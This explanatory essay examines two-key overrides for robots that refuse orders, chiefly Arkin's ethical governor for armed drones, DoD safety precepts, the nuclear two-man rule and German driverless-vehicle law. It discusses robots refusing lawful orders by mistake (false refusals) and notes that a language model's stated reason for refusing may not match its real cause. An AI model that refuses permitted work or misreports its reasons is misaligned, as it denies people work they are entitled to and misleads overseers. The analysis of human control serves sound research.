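# Two-key overrides for robots that refuse orders: human control and responsibility

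## What is a two-key override, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A two-key override lets two authorised people force a robot to carry out an order it has refused. Both must act separately, much as two officers each turn a key to launch a missile. The idea comes mainly from the debate over armed robots, where Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, worked out the best-known version with colleagues in the late 2000s. The question of how people should be able to override a refusal also arises for any other machine designed to refuse some orders. No one appears to have published a trial of a two-key override on a robot that refuses orders, so most of the evidence about how one would perform comes from comparisons with medicine, aviation and driving.

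Suppose a commander orders an armed drone to fire on a large group of enemy fighters it is watching. The drone's software classes the fighters as lawful targets but places them inside a cemetery, and one of its rules forbids attacks on religious and cultural sites, so the drone refuses. The commander thinks the refusal is a mistake. The map may be out of date and the graves half a mile away, or the fighters may have chosen the cemetery because they expect nobody to shoot at them there.

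Something close to this happened in Afghanistan in July 2006, except that people, rather than a robot, decided to hold fire. According to CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban*, American forces considered bombing more than 100 Taliban insurgents but decided against it after determining that the group was on cemetery grounds, probably holding a funeral. NBC News put the number at 190 and reported that Army officers had wanted to fire missiles from a Predator drone, but the rules of engagement stopped them. The military's own statement gave no reason for the decision. Defense officials also said they made no promise to spare such sites every time, since militants often take cover in them, so a human officer could have argued for an exception. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, later turned the incident into a test scenario for their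 software. In that test, the software correctly warned the user before the mission that the rules prohibited firing on targets near cultural property, and nobody tried to overrule it.

A robot that always obeyed would avoid the whole dispute, but it would also carry out orders that it should refuse. The other scenario that Arkin and colleagues tested re-enacts video of an Apache helicopter firing on three insurgents who are planting a bomb. The helicopter kills two and wounds the third, and the pilot is then told to kill the wounded man. An obedient robot would kill him. It would also carry out orders that contained honest mistakes, such as a wrong grid reference, without the hesitation that a human pilot might show.

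If the designer instead builds a robot that nobody can overrule, the people who wrote its rules have decided the matter months earlier, and an officer who knows something they did not know cannot act on it. The case is harder when the robot has applied the law correctly and the commander still wants to fire. Arkin and colleagues draw here on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that a leader may override the laws of war only in the face of "imminent catastrophe", and must then carry the guilt. They would let only humans make that choice. But they generally recommend against using the override and suggest that leaving it out may be wise, because operators could then not use the robot to break the laws of war and the system could err only by holding fire.

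### Refusals, overrides and control

A refusal here means a robot's deliberate decision not to carry out an order that it has understood and could carry out, so a robot with a flat battery is not refusing. In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) list five things a robot should check before it accepts an order: whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, whether it can do so now given its other goals, whether its role obliges it to obey this person, and whether the act would violate a norm. A robot that fails either of the first two checks is unable to do the task, and an override cannot change that. If it turns down an order because of either of the last two, it is refusing. For example, a care-home robot ordered to stay in the common area has reason to refuse when a resident asks it to come to a bedroom, even though it could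 go.

Military guidance already describes machines that decline orders because of safety limits or encoded rules. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) says that an unmanned system should recognise an invalid command, not perform it, report it, and fall back on a predefined action, which may be to do nothing. The guide defines an invalid command as one that the system is not allowed to perform in its current mode or is not capable of performing, so it groups refusal and inability together. The difference is essential for an override, because two officers can set aside a prohibition but cannot make a drone fire a missile it does not carry.

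Laboratory robots have refused orders for less serious reasons. In one experiment that Briggs and colleagues describe, participants told a small humanoid robot to knock over towers of soda cans, including a red tower that the robot was just finishing when they met it. The robot protested at the order to knock down the red tower and showed signs of distress if the participant persisted. It obeyed after three repeated requests, but roughly a third to a half of the participants ended the task before then. Repeating the order was therefore a kind of override, and one persistent person could use it alone. The stakes were far lower than with missiles, so the results are weak evidence of what a commander under fire would do. They do suggest that a robot's objection can change what people do, which is worrying if the objection is mistaken.

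Language models add a third ground for refusal. Their developers train them to decline requests that look harmful, so a robot that relies on such a model to turn speech into plans may decline an order for the same reason. An operator can look up an encoded rule that blocked an order, but a trained tendency to decline has no list of prohibitions to check, and the model's explanation of its refusal may not match the actual cause. Someone deciding whether to overrule the robot then has less information to use.

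A false refusal is a refusal of an order that was lawful and right. The drone's refusal is false if its map is out of date and no cemetery lies under the target, but correct if the cemetery is there and the strike would be a crime. The commander sees the same message on the screen in both cases, so any mechanism for overriding false refusals will also override correct ones.

An override is a human action that replaces the robot's decision with the human's. A positive override makes or lets the robot do what it refused to do, and a negative override stops it from doing what it was about to do. Arkin and colleagues want two people for a positive override but only one, at the operator's console, for a negative override, which they compare to an emergency stop. Requiring more people for a positive override makes sense if a wrongful shot is worse than a wrongly withheld one. That is usually true,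 but not always, since a drone may be the only thing protecting a patrol under attack. Each person whose separate authorisation a two-key override needs is a key-holder. The key can be a piece of metal, a code or a signed electronic message.

According to Arkin and colleagues, the override changes the robot's status. Before the override, the robot is autonomous, meaning that people give it a mission and it makes its own decisions within that mission without asking for direct authorisation. Afterwards, it acts as an extension of a soldier, under a person's direct authority, especially in its use of lethal force. But this is only a change in how the robot is defined. The commander who overrides the drone still relies on the same cameras and map, and now has less help from the software that raised the objection.

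A robot can be called an extension of a person who has little real control over what it does. That person lacks "meaningful human control", which is control good enough for the system's conduct to respond to human reasons and for others to fairly hold a human responsible for that conduct. An officer who presses a button without knowing why the drone refused has only mechanical control.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

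Arkin and colleagues write that once operators override the robot they "must accept all responsibility for their actions". They were answering, among others, the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued that it would be unjust to hold a commanding officer responsible for what a fully autonomous weapon did. Writers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, in which a machine causes harm and no one can fairly be held responsible. An override seems to close the gap because two people have authorized the act. How far it does so depends on which of at least four meanings of "responsibility" one has in mind.

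Suppose that two officers override the drone in the cemetery, and the missile kills mourners who were not fighters. In the first sense, being responsible means having caused the harm. The officers, the drone, the analyst who misread the video and the engineer who built the firing circuit all did. This sense carries no moral judgement, as when we say that a storm was responsible for a power cut.

Being blameworthy is narrower, because a person deserves blame for a harm only if they did something wrong and had no adequate excuse. Whether each officer deserves blame therefore depends on what they knew or should have found out, and on what else they could have done. If the first officer lied to the second about the intelligence, the second may have turned the key in good faith and deserve little or no blame.

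That second officer is still answerable, which means he or she must explain the decision to other people and respond to their criticism of it. People are often answerable because of the post they hold. A ship's captain, for example, has to explain a collision that happened while she was asleep, and she may have a perfectly good explanation.

Legal liability, finally, is exposure to a legal consequence such as punishment or an order to pay compensation. A company may owe damages for a defective product even if no one there behaved badly, and someone who behaved very badly may not be liable because no statute covers the act or no court has jurisdiction.

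In practice, the duty to explain, causation, legal liability and blame do not always fall on the same person, and a two-key override affects some more than others. A log of who turned each key, and when, quickly identifies who has to answer for the decision. It also gives investigators a starting point on causation and may serve as evidence in court. It is little help in assigning blame, because a signature shows that a person agreed but not what the person understood. The demand that operators accept "all" responsibility is therefore too simple. A person can accept the duty to explain, but agreeing to take the blame does not by itself make anyone blameworthy, and an officer's signature does not make the engineer who wrote a bad rule innocent.

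### From missile keys to a safety precept

The idea of two keys comes from nuclear weapons. According to the encyclopedia entry *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental*, the United States introduced the "two-man rule" in the late 1950s, requiring simultaneous actions by two people to fire any nuclear weapon, to reduce the risk that a single deranged officer or an unauthorised civilian could set one off. Iklé (1958), in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, proposed locks on the weapons themselves, and in 1962 most American nuclear weapons received what were in effect combination locks. Unlike a lock, which keeps out people who lack the code, the second person guards against misuse by someone with authorised access.

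Missile silos enforce the rule physically. *Two-man rule*, from The President and the Bomb, describes launch keys placed too far apart for one person to turn both within the short time allowed. For other work, the rule relies on procedure. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) states that the rule is meant to ensure that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a weapon or its critical components. The Air Force requires both people to be certified as reliable, to know the task's safety and security requirements, and to be able to detect a wrong step promptly. The instruction allows people to break the rule when an emergency immediately threatens personnel or the security of a weapon.

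The two-person rule governs access to nuclear weapons and does not give anyone a second vote on whether to use them. The President is the sole authority for using American nuclear weapons, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters. The missile officer with the second key checks that an order is genuine and that the crew follow the procedure, and both questions have a correct answer written down in advance. The second key-holder in the cemetery case would have to decide whether the robot has misjudged a target, or whether an emergency justifies breaking a rule, and no checklist settles those questions. The nuclear rule is good evidence that two keys can stop a rogue individual, but much weaker evidence that two people will judge a disputed order better than one.

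The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) extends the two-key idea from missiles to robots. It sets out design principles, or "precepts", for the people who buy and build unmanned systems. Design safety precept 15 (DSP-15) requires at least two "independent and unique validated messages in the proper sequence" before a weapon fires. Each message must result from a separate action by the "authorized entity(ies)".

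The guide's explanatory notes identify the two messages as an arm command and a fire command. The weapon must not fire on the arm command alone, and it must check that the two arrived in the right order. This is meant to prevent accidents in which a single failure, such as a short circuit or a slip of the hand, both arms and fires the weapon. The wording does not require two people, since the bracketed plural allows for a single entity, and the Department of Defense defines an authorised entity as an individual operator or a "control element". One operator who flips an arming switch and then presses a trigger would satisfy the precept. An operator working with a machine apparently would too. In one of the guide's examples, a satellite-navigation device on the drone blocks arming until the drone reaches a chosen area, and the fire command comes from elsewhere.

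Arkin and colleagues call their rule a "slightly modified" version of this precept, but the changes are larger than that suggests. Their rule governs overriding the robot's ethical control rather than ordinary firing. It requires messages from two different authorised command entities, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior. The 2007 guide seems to rule out only that both messages come from the launching platform, but Arkin and colleagues insist that neither may. Their changes turn an interlock against accidental firing into a requirement that two people agree to overrule a machine. This may well be a good change, but DSP-15 as written gives it little support, and citing the precept as if the Pentagon had endorsed two-person overrides is a mistake.

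The August 2021 edition of the guide weakens the link further. DSP-15 now covers common controls and displays for functions such as manual override and ending a mission, so that operators make fewer errors when they move between systems. The two-message rule still appears, but among the detailed considerations under DSP-4, which concerns unintended firing. It now uses "should" instead of "shall", but so do all the precepts in the new edition, so this probably reflects drafting style more than a change in intent. The messages now come from a "controller entity", and the Department of Defense allows a control entity to be either software or a human.

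Elsewhere, the 2021 guide includes a second human, but only to prevent a shot. In its example, the control entity mistakenly asks permission to fire on friendly forces, and a commander who recognises them refuses. None of the 36 precepts provides for two people to force through a command that the system has rejected. The guide does recommend, where appropriate and feasible, that an operator be able to take control of the system, and that switching from autonomous to manual operation be quick and intuitive. One person could therefore get around the drone's refusal by switching to manual control, without a second key, unless the prohibition on firing also applies in manual mode.

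## How would a two-key override work inside a robot?

A prohibition's location in the software determines whether it still applies after someone switches the robot to manual control. Arkin and colleagues put prohibitions in a component called the ethical governor, which stands between the part of the robot that proposes actions and the part that controls its weapons. Another component, the responsibility advisor, briefs the operator before the mission, explains refusals and manages overrides. The 2009 design is detailed enough for a reader to follow an override from the robot's refusal to the shot, and to find some mistakes in the design.

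### How the governor reaches a refusal

The governor applies two sets of rules. Forbidding constraints describe what the robot must never do with its weapons. Most come from the laws of war, such as the bans on attacking hospitals and cultural property, and they stay in the robot's long-term memory between missions. Obligating constraints describe what the robot must attack on a particular mission, and they are kept in short-term memory. They come from the rules of engagement, a force's instructions on when and where to use its weapons. The rules of engagement can also add prohibitions, such as a ban on firing outside a designated area.

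The robot has permission to fire only if the shot would break no prohibition and at least one obligation calls for it. Arkin (2010), in *What's Next Indeed!*, a set of lecture slides, gives a formula for this that amounts to:

Permission to fire = (the shot breaks no prohibition) AND (at least one obligation requires it)

The requirement of an obligation is stricter than the law, which allows a soldier to shoot an enemy fighter whom nobody specifically told him to shoot. Arkin and colleagues deny the robot that freedom because they want every use of force to trace back to the person who wrote the obligation and the person who accepted it before the mission began.

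The result is a single true-or-false value, the permission-to-fire variable. In the cemetery case, the drone finds a large group of enemy fighters, which its rules of engagement oblige it to attack. But in the team's prototype, the prohibition on attacking cultural property takes effect if the drone has identified a target with enough confidence and the target is close to a cultural landmark. Both conditions hold here, and no obligation can outweigh a prohibition, so the governor sets the variable to false, blocks the shot and reports which rule it applied.

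Permission can also be false when no prohibition applies. Suppose the commander orders the drone to attack a lone fighter in an empty field, but the mission's obligations cover only large groups and vehicles. The shot may be lawful, but the drone holds fire because nothing requires it. Unlike in the cemetery case, the officer has no specific rule to dispute or set aside, because the drone refused only for lack of an instruction covering this target.

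### From refusal to override

Suppose the commander thinks the drone's map is wrong and wants the strike to go ahead. The responsibility advisor first shows the operator each forbidding constraint that the shot would violate, with an explanation and any expert opinions on similar cases. The operator can ask for more detail, including a restatement of the relevant law, and must then acknowledge each violation separately by ticking a box. In the cemetery there would be one box to tick, and a hospital within range of the blast would add a second.

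The two key-holders, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, then enter their codes, and the responsibility advisor checks that both are valid and arrive in the right order. Only the operator has to read and acknowledge the violated constraints. Arkin and colleagues don't describe a matching screen for the superior, who could enter a code after hearing only the operator's account of the problem. The second key would be a better check if the superior had to read the same warning, and that requirement would be easy to add.

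Once the advisor accepts the override, it logs the event and immediately notifies higher authorities and legal counsel. The message is also supposed to go to "International Authorities", though Arkin and colleagues do not name any. The lawyers cannot veto the override because they hear about it only after the key-holders have granted it. The message is partly meant as a deterrent. Arkin told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that it "hopefully would discourage soldiers from making illegal engagements". It might well discourage an officer who knows that the strike is a crime, but it might also discourage one who is right about the map and does not want to have to justify the override to lawyers.

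The governor keeps checking for violations after the override. If the shot would still break a rule when the operator is about to fire, the system displays another warning before the operator can fire. Arkin and colleagues call this a "two-trigger" pull. Unlike the two-key rule, it needs only one person, who has to confirm the decision after reading the warning.

They recommend the same warning when an operator takes direct control of the weapon. The robot's objection would then remain after a switch to manual mode, but only as advice. Taking direct control sets permission to true, just as a positive override does, so it should also require two keys. Otherwise, an impatient operator could avoid the procedure by taking the controls.

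Stopping the robot is much simpler because the operator acts alone at the console, and permission becomes false at once. The advisor should still show which obligations the operator is neglecting, but the operator does not have to read the explanation before stopping the robot.

There are good reasons to let one person stop the robot but require two to make it fire. If the operator sees children join the group just before launch, calling a superior could take longer than the launch itself. A mistaken stop is also easier to correct, because the operator can release it and let the drone fire a minute later, whereas nobody can bring back the people a missile has killed. And a stop cannot make the robot break any of its forbidding constraints, since they all restrict the use of force. A careless or malicious operator could use a stop to leave soldiers without protection, but not to turn the drone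 on civilians.

Both kinds of override need a working radio link. If the enemy jams it, the officers cannot override the drone's refusal, and the drone holds fire. The operator also cannot use the stop button to halt an attack that the governor has permitted, so the attack can go ahead unless the designers have made the drone hold fire whenever it loses contact.

### The truth table

Arkin and colleagues combine the governor's setting with the override using "exclusive or", usually written XOR. This is a logical operation whose result is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The override therefore reverses whatever the governor has decided:

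| Governor's setting | Operator override | Final permission to fire | In the cemetery case |
|---|---|---|---|
| False (do not fire) | False (no override) | False (cannot fire) | The drone's map places the fighters among graves, and it holds fire. |
| False (do not fire) | True (override) | True (can fire) | Two officers conclude that the map is wrong and override the refusal. |
| True (permission to fire) | False (no override) | True (can fire) | The map shows open ground, and the drone can attack without asking anyone. |
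| True (permission to fire) | True (override) | False (cannot fire) | The map shows open ground, but the operator sees children and stops the attack. |

XOR lets one variable handle both kinds of override. When two officers reverse a "do not fire", they set aside the governor's whole verdict, including any prohibitions they have not thought about. They can also reverse the verdict when the drone held fire only because no obligation applied. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that this use of the override could lead to atrocities.

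They also describe a narrower method, in which the operator removes one or more individual constraints. Each constraint in the prototype governor has a flag that marks it as active or inactive, and the team intended the flag to record operator overrides as well. If the officers switched off only the rule about cultural property, the governor could check the shot again under the remaining rules. The drone could then fire into the cemetery but would still refuse if the blast would reach a hospital.

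If a programmer followed both descriptions literally, the officers could complete every step of the override and still leave the drone unable to fire. Once they remove the only constraint that the shot would violate, the governor's own setting changes to "fire". If the override variable is also true, XOR reverses that setting and the drone cannot fire.

### When the governor's verdict changes

The same thing can happen without anyone removing a constraint. Arkin and colleagues do not discuss this problem. It is an inference from their truth table, and no one has reported it in a working robot.

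In the team's prototype, the governor gathers fresh evidence and applies its rules again each time the robot proposes an action. Suppose that two officers override the drone's refusal to fire on fighters in a cemetery, and the drone needs a minute to reach a firing position. During that minute the fighters walk onto an open road, where the drone's orders still require it to attack them. No prohibition applies any more, so the governor's setting changes from "do not fire" to "fire". But the override is still on, and XOR turns two true values into false, so the drone cannot fire now that the governor's setting matches the officers' decision. To attack, the officers would have to work out what had happened and cancel their own override.

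The reverse case is more dangerous. The fighters are on the road and the governor has permitted an attack, but the operator notices children among them and presses the stop. The override reverses "fire" to "cannot fire", as it should. Then the whole group walks into the cemetery, and the governor's setting changes to "do not fire". Because the stop is still on, the table now gives "can fire". The button the operator pressed to protect the children now permits an attack on them at a protected site, although no second person has agreed and nobody has entered a code.

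Even with permission to fire, another part of the robot would still have to propose the shot before a launch. But the governor, which is meant to block such proposals, cannot do so in this state. The further warning before firing might help the operator catch the mistake if they were controlling the weapon directly, but it would not help if the drone were acting on its own.

A programmer could avoid both failures by making an override lapse whenever the situation changes, and Arkin may have had this in mind. The formula in his 2010 slides keeps XOR but writes the override as OVERRIDE(Si), where Si is a particular situation. On this reading, the officers' override applies while the fighters are in the cemetery and ends when they reach the road. The drone can then attack on the governor's own verdict, as it should.

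The operator's stop would lapse in the same way, but an emergency stop should last until a person ends it. Suppose the fighters and the children walk further along the road, and the software counts this as a new situation. The governor still permits the attack and the old stop no longer applies, so the drone can fire even though nobody has released the button.

A better solution is to give the two kinds of override separate commands. Call them "permit", which needs two key-holders, and "forbid", which needs one person. The rule then becomes:

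Final permission = (the governor's setting is "fire" OR permit is on) AND forbid is off

The two designs give the same results at first, and differ once the governor's verdict changes:

| Situation | Final permission with XOR | Final permission with separate commands |
|---|---|---|
| The governor's setting is "do not fire", and two officers override it. | Can fire | Can fire |
| The setting changes to "fire" while their override is on. | Cannot fire | Can fire |
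| The governor's setting is "fire", and the operator stops the robot. | Cannot fire | Cannot fire |
| The setting changes to "do not fire" while the stop is on. | Can fire | Cannot fire |

With separate commands, which require one extra variable, a change in the governor's verdict can no longer reverse a person's instruction. If two officers permit a shot and the operator then forbids it, the drone holds fire, in keeping with the principle that one person should be able to stop it.

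The officers' permission is too broad. If the fighters move from the cemetery into a hospital while the permit is still on, the drone could fire at the hospital, which the officers never considered. A safer permit would switch off only the rule the officers have examined, only for the target they considered, and would expire after a short time. The stop should be as broad as possible and not expire.

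Arkin and colleagues' design already lets the operator remove constraints one at a time, which is much of what a narrow permit needs. But removing constraints cannot help when the drone holds fire because no obligation applies, as with the lone fighter in the field. The officers would then have to add an obligation stating what they want the drone to attack. That seems right, because they would be giving a new order to kill someone rather than correcting a mistake about an old one.

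### What Arkin's team built and tested

The US Army Research Office funded the project with a three-year, $300,000 grant. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), the final report to that office, lists prototypes of both the governor and the responsibility advisor, which the team built in MissionLab, the laboratory's software for specifying and simulating robot missions. Arkin and colleagues describe the advisor as only partially implemented. The part they demonstrated runs before the mission starts, when there is no refusal to override.

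The pre-mission advisor takes a user through five steps. First, the user enters their name, military identification number and the date of their latest training, which the software checks against a stand-in for the military's information network. Next, the user picks a mission from a list that a commander has approved. The software then shows the mission's obligations one at a time, with related news stories and the laws that apply, and the user must accept each obligation. It then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the user's training. Finally, the user types their name to accept responsibility for the mission, and the advisor passes the rules to the governor.

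To test this, an experimenter played a naive user who tries to log on and carry out a mission in the cemetery and helicopter scenarios. The team wanted to know whether the software would show the user every obligation and prohibition, and they report that it did. In the cemetery scenario, it showed an obligation to fire on the targets alongside the prohibition. In the helicopter scenario, it showed obligations towards prisoners of war.

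This is a reasonable first check that the software retrieves the right rules and displays them, but it provides almost no evidence about how people would behave. The user was an experimenter pretending to be naive, not a tired officer who had clicked through the same warnings many times, and there was no second key-holder. Arkin and colleagues were still running experiments on whether advised users follow the laws of war more closely than unadvised ones.

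The team tested the governor separately, on a simulated fixed-wing drone. In one scenario, the drone detected enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery, its control software proposed an attack, and the governor blocked it. The refusal worked, at least in simulation with a correct map, but the scenario ended without an attempt to override it.

There is less evidence that the team built a working override. Arkin's final report lists a video of an "operator interface for the ethical governor", which suggests that the team built at least some screens for an operator, but this doesn't show that two people entered codes and the software responded correctly. Arkin's book on the project, also from 2009, presents the override interface as conceptual, whereas it describes a prototype of the governor and a preliminary version of the pre-mission advisor. A trial with two key-holders and a verdict that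 changed halfway through would probably have exposed the problem with XOR.

If the designers left out the positive override, as they suggest might be wise, the logic would be simple: the drone could fire only when the governor permitted it and nobody had pressed the stop. The problem with XOR would also disappear, because people could only take permission away. But their claim that such a system could err only by holding fire is true only of mistakes people make when they overrule the governor. The governor could still make its own mistakes. If the drone's map left out a real cemetery, for example, the governor would permit an attack there, and removing the positive override would not prevent it.

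Without the override, officers could respond to a false refusal only by fixing the map or the rule after the mission. They would still need two keys to change the laws of war stored in long-term memory, because the team's design for the governor requires two-key permission for that. That decision is slower, and the people making it would not have a target on the screen. But a bad change to the stored rules would affect every later mission, rather than the one strike affected by a bad override.

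It is unclear whether the Pentagon adopted any of this. "You just finish the project, hand it in, and get little or no feedback," Arkin told Communications of the ACM.

Some later work has taken up the idea of checking a robot's conduct against explicit ethical rules. In an interview with the robotics website Robohub, Arkin described an "intervening" ethical governor for health care, which helps manage the relationship between a patient and a caregiver rather than letting two people overrule a robot. The Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university in California, has a project on "Ethical Control" for unmanned vessels, which demonstrates its principles by playing back scenarios in simulation. The project aims to give commanders confidence when they authorise such vessels to use lethal force. Researchers at the school have also written mission plans with explicit conditions, including points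 where a human must intervene. In such a plan, the designers decide in advance when the robot needs a person, whereas a positive override begins with a refusal that the person giving the order may not have expected.

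## Which refusals should people be able to override?

Whether people should be able to override a robot's refusal depends on why it refused and who would be hurt if it was right. Correcting an out-of-date map is quite different from wanting to fire despite knowing that the graves are there, but under Arkin's design two officers follow the same procedure in both cases.

### The grounds for refusal

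Briggs and colleagues set five tests for an order. If a robot refuses because it lacks the knowledge or physical capacity to carry out the order, an override cannot make it able to. A person could in principle override a refusal based on timing, role or permissibility, but would have to be right about something different in each case.

When a robot refuses an order because it is putting another task first, the case for an override depends on how urgent that other task is. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) imagine a nurse robot that declines to fetch a patient a glass of water because another patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest. The thirsty patient may not have noticed the emergency, and an override could kill the other patient. If the robot had put off fetching the water to finish dusting a shelf, the patient would have a good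 case for overriding it.

In a role-based refusal, the robot refuses because the person giving the order lacks the authority to give it. Briggs and colleagues give the example of a stranger in the street who tells a robot to follow him. The robot should decline, and it would make little sense to let the stranger override the refusal, because he has no authority over the robot. The robot's owner doesn't need an override, because she can give the order herself.

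Permissibility is harder. In another of their examples, a contractor laying a floor asks a robot for one more plank, and the robot tears a board off the neighbour's fence. Briggs and colleagues want the robot to understand that the order did not cover other people's property. But if the contractor had asked for a plank from the fence next door, they think the robot could infer that it had consent to take one. That seems too generous, because the consent has to come from the neighbour, and the robot has heard only from the contractor. Like the contractor, people who override a refusal often supply a fact that would make the act permissible but that the robot cannot check.

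Briggs and colleagues also count needless damage to the robot as a reason to object. In their rewrite of an Isaac Asimov story, a robot declines to collect selenium because caustic vapours would damage it. An engineer persuades it to go, without using a code or a key, by explaining that the crew cannot restore power without the selenium and may die.

### Which refusals a user may overturn

Slavkovik and colleagues propose which refusals a user should be able to overturn. Their short position paper has no experiments and concerns robots in general rather than weapons. They argue that machines are sometimes wrong, so it would be irresponsible never to give people "the last word". The table below shows their proposal, with examples from the paper.

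| Why the robot refuses | Can the user override it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The task is not feasible. | No | A homeowner orders a sandwich, but there is no food in the house. |
| The act would endanger the user. | Yes | A surgeon orders a medical robot to take a risky approach. |
| The act would endanger the surroundings, including other people. | No | An order would put workers near an industrial robot at risk. |
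| The act would damage the machine. | Only in an emergency | A passenger tells a robot taxi to drive off-road. |
| The act is illegal, unethical or antisocial. | Yes | A passenger orders an illegal U-turn. |
| The act is inefficient. | Only in an emergency | Someone tells a cleaning robot to mop up a spill that another robot is due to clean. |

Slavkovik and colleagues would require the robot to justify its refusal and the user to show authority and accept liability for what follows, though it is doubtful that anyone can take on liability just by agreeing to it. If the robot objects on legal or ethical grounds, the user must also argue the point with it in a structured dialogue. They do not say what would end that dialogue, and they do not require a second person at any stage.

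Some examples do not fit the table. The surgeon is the robot's user, but the patient bears the risk. The case therefore belongs under danger to other people, where the user has no override, unless the patient's consent changes that.

The paper's robot guide dog raises a different problem. Its blind owner tells it to cross on a green light while a driver is running the red. The danger is to the user, so the owner could insist according to the table, but elsewhere in the paper Slavkovik and colleagues put this case among those where the user should have no choice. A sensible way to reconcile the two is to consider what the owner knows. People can accept a risk to themselves only if they are aware of it, so an owner who doesn't know about the car has not accepted the risk. If the robot has warned her and she still wants to cross, the case for letting her is better, though few owners would probably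 insist.

The rule about efficiency is odd too. Slavkovik and colleagues' example of an immoral order is telling an assistant robot to send phishing emails. A user with the right authority could force the robot to send them by accepting liability and completing the dialogue, but could have a spill mopped up early only in an emergency. It is hard to see why a cleaning schedule should have more protection than fraud victims. There may still be a good reason to protect a robot's schedule, since a robot that anyone can divert will neglect other people.

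### Illegal acts and dangerous acts

Slavkovik and colleagues would let a user force a robot to break the law but not to endanger bystanders, and their main reason is consent. Workers near an industrial robot have not agreed to the risk and cannot override the robot themselves, so its operator should not be able to accept the risk for them. But they also see machines as tools that extend a person's will, so someone who understands that an act is illegal and accepts liability for it should be able to have the machine do it.

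This argument has some merit, because laws are general and sometimes give silly results in particular cases. A taxi that refuses to make an illegal U-turn on an empty street when its passenger needs to reach a hospital protects nobody. A human driver could make the turn and pay the fine, but a taxi with no override removes that choice.

But consent does not separate illegal acts from dangerous ones. People who lose their savings to a phishing email have not consented either, so if lack of consent rules out endangering bystanders, it also rules out many crimes. A better rule would let a user force an illegal act only if it did not threaten serious financial or physical harm to anyone who had not agreed to it. This would allow the U-turn and forbid the phishing emails.

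An article on robot disobedience in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, proposes a stricter rule, that robots "should never perform illegal actions". That would also rule out the U-turn. The article also describes a laboratory robot whose general rule lets it refuse any order that could possibly cause harm. This rule is reasonable if a person can overrule the robot, but it is much too broad for refusals that nobody can override, because almost every car journey could cause harm. A designer who wants danger to others to trigger a refusal that nobody can override has to specify how likely and how serious the danger must be.

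Many orders are both illegal and dangerous, such as an order to drive through a red light at a busy junction. Slavkovik and colleagues do not say which rule should apply, but one design they sketch suggests an answer. In it, the robot checks whether an order is feasible, then whether it is safe, then whether it breaks a legal or ethical norm, and finally whether it is efficient. It would refuse to run the light on safety grounds before considering the traffic law, so the user could not override the refusal. The U-turn on the empty street would pass the safety check, and the passenger could override the legal objection.

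The same scheme would stop an armed drone from ever firing, since a weapon is meant to endanger people. To apply it to weapons, "danger to others" would have to mean danger to people whom the laws of war protect. In the cemetery case, the officers could then override an objection that concerned only the graves if everyone present was a fighter, but they could not override an objection that concerned mourners. This is much stricter than Arkin's design, which lets two key-holders override any prohibition.

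### The German rule for driverless vehicles

German law already draws a similar line for driverless vehicles. The rules came into force on 28 July 2021, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021), and apply to vehicles such as shuttle buses that drive themselves within an approved area. A person called the technical supervisor can intervene from outside the vehicle. The rules are in sections 1d to 1l of the Road Traffic Act. The government proposed them and gave its reasons in a bill to parliament, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021).

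Section 1e(2), number 5, requires the vehicle's equipment to check any manoeuvre that the supervisor specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger people in traffic or people who are not involved, the vehicle must not carry it out and must put itself into a "minimal-risk state". In practice, it stops in the safest place it can and turns on its hazard lights. The provision has no exception for a supervisor who insists. The list of changes in the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) shows that the Bundestag changed several parts of the bill before passing it but did not change number 5.

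The supervisor has more power when the only obstacle is a traffic rule. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking the rule, it goes into the minimal-risk state, suggests manoeuvres that would get it moving again, and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge them. The supervisor can then approve one. In its reasons for the bill, the government gives the examples of using the oncoming lane to get around a crashed car and passing a traffic light that is stuck on red.

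The government's draft required the supervisor to release a suggested manoeuvre as soon as the vehicle signalled it, as long as the data allowed an assessment. The Bundestag added that the supervisor must evaluate the manoeuvre and that the manoeuvre must not endanger road safety. A supervisor can therefore release an illegal manoeuvre only if it is safe.

A supervisor can release a manoeuvre without anyone else's approval, and the law relies on records instead of a second key. The vehicle's registered keeper must store the number and times of these releases, along with any commands sent to the vehicle from outside. After an accident, other people can demand the data if they need it for a legal claim. A 2026 overview by the Bundestag's research service lists the supervisor as a new party who can be held liable.

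The drawback of the rule about danger is that the vehicle decides whether a manoeuvre is dangerous. If it mistakes a plastic bag for a child, the supervisor cannot order it to drive on. The supervisor can deactivate it at any time, and so can its passengers under another of the Bundestag's changes, but deactivation also leaves the vehicle in a minimal-risk state. A false refusal mostly causes delay for a shuttle bus that has already stopped somewhere safe, but it could lead to deaths if the vehicle is a fire engine.

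Section 1k of the German law lets the armed forces, police, fire brigades and rescue services use vehicles that depart from the technical requirements, if those vehicles are built or equipped for official duties. Users must still take due account of public safety and depart from the rules only as far as strictly necessary. The legislature has denied bus companies a positive override while leaving room for the army to have one. The German rule is good evidence that a country can make some refusals final in ordinary traffic, but it is not a guide to what the army should do with an armed robot.

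### Should there be a positive override at all?

The case for having no positive override is strongest for weapons. Arkin and colleagues suggest that designers might leave it out, because a robot should err only by holding fire. A robot also has less to lose by holding fire than a soldier, who may be killed by hesitating. That risk is why soldiers who harm civilians often plead self-defence. As Arkin and colleagues point out, no such plea is needed for a robot, which can and should put civilian lives above its own survival.

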